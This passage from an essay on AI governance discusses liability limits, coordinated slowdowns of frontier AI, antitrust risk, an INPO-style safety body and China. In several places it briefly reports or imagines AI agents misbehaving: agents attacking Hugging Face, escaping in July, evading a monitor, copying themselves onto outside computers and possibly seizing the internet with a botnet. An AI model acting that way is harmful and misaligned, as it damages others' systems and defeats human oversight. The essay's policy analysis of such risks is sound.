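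SB 53's revenue threshold spares small developers most of its duties, but the EU's product liability rules apply to almost any business that sells software. Free software that people share outside a business is exempt from the EU rules. A start-up with $5 million could fail after one serious claim, however careful it had been. Liability also deters a small company less than a large one, because a company can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would fix the incentive, as it does for car drivers, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

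### Harm too large to pay for

Even the largest companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Japan makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to arrange only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the site. The government later estimated that the 2011 disaster cost more than ¥20 trillion, and the state had to rescue the company. If an AI system accidentally caused $10 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $1 trillion, the threat of liability would make the developer account for at most a tenth of the harm.

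In 2024, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge companies for such risks in advance by awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion more harm than a company could pay for, and experts expect 200 lesser accidents of the same kind for each catastrophe. Extra damages of $5 billion for each lesser accident would make the company bear the full expected cost while it could still pay.

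Courts would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to large ones, which nobody knows. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual loss. If the attack on Hugging Face did $10 million of damage, a court would probably award no more than about $90 million in punitive damages, or half a day of Anthropic's revenue. Larger awards would take a new statute. If everyone on earth died, the worst outcome in the nonprofits' complaint, nobody would be left to sue, so only measures that work beforehand could help.

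## Whether companies can slow down together

Fines and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Developers could act earlier by pacing, which means slowing the training or release of more capable models so that safeguards can keep up. Their leaders say no company can do much of this alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would mainly change which company leads.

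Whether that is true depends on how long the pause lasts. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can finish by itself doubles about every four months. Suppose one developer pauses while its rivals continue at that rate. After two weeks, the rivals' models can handle tasks about 8 percent longer than its own can, a difference few customers would notice. After a year, they can handle tasks eight times as long. OpenAI gave something up when it paused training for two weeks, but it stayed at the frontier.

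In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He was convinced in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A company that paused development alone for a year would probably drop out of the leading group, so a slowdown on this scale has to be joint, but that does not justify skipping a two-week test.

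### Why companies underinvest in shared protection

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines what would happen after a company's safeguards failed. If an agent copied itself onto outside computers, cloud providers would have to cut it off, other developers would have to check their own systems, and hospitals might have to switch to paper. Companies' safety frameworks cover prevention at length but include very little about who would do what after such an accident. Mengesha argues that companies neglect this planning because one company would have to pay for work that benefits everybody.

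Suppose an emergency team costs $60 million a year. It would save each of six developers $20 million a year in expected losses, and save everyone else $300 million. No developer will pay $60 million to save $20 million. If all six split the cost, each pays $10 million and gains $10 million overall. But each would do better still if the other five paid $12 million each and it paid nothing, so the team may never exist unless something binds the developers to share the cost.

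Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When players didn't know exactly how much they needed, cooperation collapsed, even though everyone understood the stakes. For AI, this suggests that a clear but somewhat arbitrary danger line could work better than a more accurate one that companies can argue about. But companies have reasons to prefer vague lines, which leave managers free to change their minds and help in bargaining with regulators.

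Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators would file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha admits that some organisations might file impressive plans they couldn't or wouldn't carry out, so he suggests bonds they would forfeit if they failed to act.

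### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down needs a shared trigger, a defined action, a way to check compliance and a penalty for leaving. For example, developers could agree to act when a model breaks into a copy of a well-defended hospital network in more than 10 of 20 attempts. They would stop training that model and any similar one, but could keep selling older models. Inspectors would check the test results and the developers' computers. The agreement would also have to specify who decides when training can resume.

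A bond can deter a company from leaving an agreement to slow down, because the company forfeits the money if it is caught. If a company would earn $2 billion by secretly carrying on, and inspectors had a 40 percent chance of catching it, the bond would have to exceed $5 billion. If the chance were 80 percent, the bond would only have to exceed $2.5 billion. Better inspection therefore reduces the bond needed to enforce an agreement.

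Felstead describes the most developed scheme of this kind, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once the danger is under control. The proposals from companies and the White House in 2026 were less complete.

| Proposal | Trigger | Action | Check | Cost of leaving |
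|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | "Severe risk", without a definition | The government tests a model before release but can't block it | Yearly outside audits | Liability and a condition on government purchases |
| OpenAI's policy statement, September | "Safety bars" that governments would set | Slow or stop development | Monitoring and incident reports | None until a law passes |
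| Amodei's plan, September | Limits on the rate of progress, for companies to agree | Improve capabilities more slowly | Embedded evaluators | Mainly bad publicity, unless governments make it compulsory |
| White House accord, September | Each company's own controls | Fix the problems that the controls find | Internal and outside auditors | None in law |
| Amodei's principles, November | Includes a speed limit on AI that builds its successors | A slowdown required by law | Audits and embedded evaluators | Whatever penalties Congress sets |

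OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building a federal framework on existing state laws and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the test would be close to optional if the agency were short-staffed. Khan also found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better versions of itself). CAISI would develop the measurements later with the companies whose models it would evaluate. The same month, Amodei called for rules like those for aircraft, and Khan notes that Anthropic's version would let the government block or reverse a release.

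OpenAI went further in September. Its head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the industry needed "shared standards, including regarding when development should slow or stop." He promised to start a voluntary effort with other developers, with or without government support, and chose monitoring as the most urgent subject. OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk, by contrast, mainly sets rules for its own models.

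Anthropic has gone furthest in checking compliance. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its embedded evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation and rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply.

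Google signed the White House accord. Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed under it to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommends some precautions to the whole industry because they do much less good if only one company adopts them.

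Companies have begun to build ways to check compliance, but not a trigger for slowing down or a penalty for noncompliance. Those would require them to give up more, because they could stop a company from doing what it wants. Any agreement that goes beyond a voluntary promise is also likely to involve lawyers.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a good defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competing on price would lead to dangerous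 work.

Felstead explains that the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses, are easier to defend than a formal pact. But notices to rivals, inspections, penalties and other features that make a pact believable are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to show that it exists.

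Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman quickly agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It doesn't allege that the companies' safety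 concerns are fake.

The public statements show that the companies favoured slower progress and talked to each other. They are weaker evidence that the companies agreed on any particular limit, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Even so, the subscribers are seeking triple damages, and whether or not they win, a cautious company lawyer might advise against attending the next meeting.

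In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, Felstead had suggested guidance under which officials would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. A law that ordered developers to stop at a set danger level would solve more of the problem, because developers who stopped to obey it wouldn't be conspiring.

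The administration seems unlikely to grant an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking for a broad exemption, more than Amodei requested in public. Constantin explains that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

### How nuclear operators share safety information

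In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Nobody made sure the lesson reached Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design in Pennsylvania. Operators there made much the same mistake 18 months later, and part of the core melted.

The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO collects reports of faults, works out which ones could happen elsewhere and warns the other plants. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The chief executives see the grades at a private meeting with their peers, but the public doesn't. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist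 Joseph Rees describes embarrassment at these meetings as a powerful motive. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s, although the NRC had also become stricter. But both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

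Peach Bottom, the plant whose control-room staff slept on duty, shows that peer pressure isn't always enough by itself. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. The owner made serious changes only after the NRC shut the reactors. Another harsh INPO review then helped push out the owner's top executives.

INPO has been able to do this lawfully largely because it deals with how members run their plants, not with how much electricity they sell or at what price. It was also easy to start because most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies with few secrets to keep from each other. Each utility also depended on the others' safety, since a second meltdown anywhere could have closed the whole industry.

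AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their training systems. Independent evaluators such as METR could do that instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, already lets members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't inspect or grade companies. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and pooled resources could also reduce safety risks.

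An AI version of INPO could have told every developer within days how the July agents got out and how to close the gap. Telling a rival how an agent evaded a monitor is also much safer legally than telling it when you plan to launch. But INPO has never asked its members to build fewer reactors. Copying it would spread good safety practice but wouldn't slow anyone down, so companies would still need the government's help to slow down together.

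### What buyers could do

Customers can set conditions on what they buy without an antitrust waiver. A government, for example, can refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed certain tests. OpenAI's blueprint and Mengesha's registry both use government contracts as a reward.

The US government already buys cloud computing this way. Since the early 2010s, cloud companies have had to pass a security review called FedRAMP to handle most federal data. Several built separate, better-protected services for the government, which shows that a large buyer can get security by insisting on it, but also that other customers may not get the same protection. Small companies have found the review slow and expensive.

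Judging by the Pentagon's 30-day target for getting new models and its dispute with Anthropic, a developer could reasonably conclude that speed and obedience currently win more contracts than caution.

Private buyers can require safety measures in their contracts. A hospital could require the developer of its AI agent to report any similar accident elsewhere within a day, keep full logs and pay for restoring records. One hospital has little bargaining power, but most American hospitals buy supplies through purchasing groups, and a group that buys for a thousand hospitals could insist on the same terms for all of them.

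There is little evidence that customers already pay for safer AI. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice, but that something similar happens with customers only "sometimes". A headline published with The Information's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic over fears about data. That suggests large customers will act to protect their own secrets, but it isn't evidence that they would pay to protect other people.

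Research on household devices supports the same conclusion. In a 2023 experiment by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 180 people made purchase decisions about internet-connected devices with security and privacy labels. They were willing to pay significantly more for better practices, and most of all for data storage that didn't identify them. They valued an extra login step least, mainly because it was inconvenient. Labels could therefore help sell safeguards that benefit buyers without inconveniencing them.

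### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies want a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". There is precedent for this concern among carmakers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their engineers had been holding technical meetings that were partly legitimate. AI developers could similarly agree on a monitoring standard and promise each other not to exceed it. Any shared standard should therefore be a minimum, and outsiders should be able to read the minutes of the companies' meetings.

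The leading companies may also want to keep their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. This is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

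Entrenchment also depends on the type of rule. A speed limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders and lets other companies catch up. Compulsory audits and tests make catching up harder, and Khan compares them to a tollbooth for start-ups. Critics who fear entrenchment therefore have more reason to worry about expensive tests than about a speed limit, unless the limit also stops newcomers from overtaking the leaders.

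Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones with downloadable weights, to approach today's frontier. He doesn't want frontier safety rules to become a way of restricting open weights, and says that most open models compete on cost and control instead of capability. His position is reasonable while open models are behind. But if the leaders slow down and the others don't, open models will reach dangerous capabilities too, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. Some of those developers train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so a slowdown at the frontier might slow them too, but probably by less.

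The same problem limits what American companies can do without China. If they took 18 months over progress that would otherwise take 12, and Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead of roughly seven or eight months would shrink by six. An extra year would eliminate it. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government. American companies can slow down by more than a few months only if at least one of these works. The AI Daily Brief reports that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that employees of AI companies have petitioned the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about an escaped agent, but the US would still need another way to verify that a Chinese data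 centre had stopped training a model.
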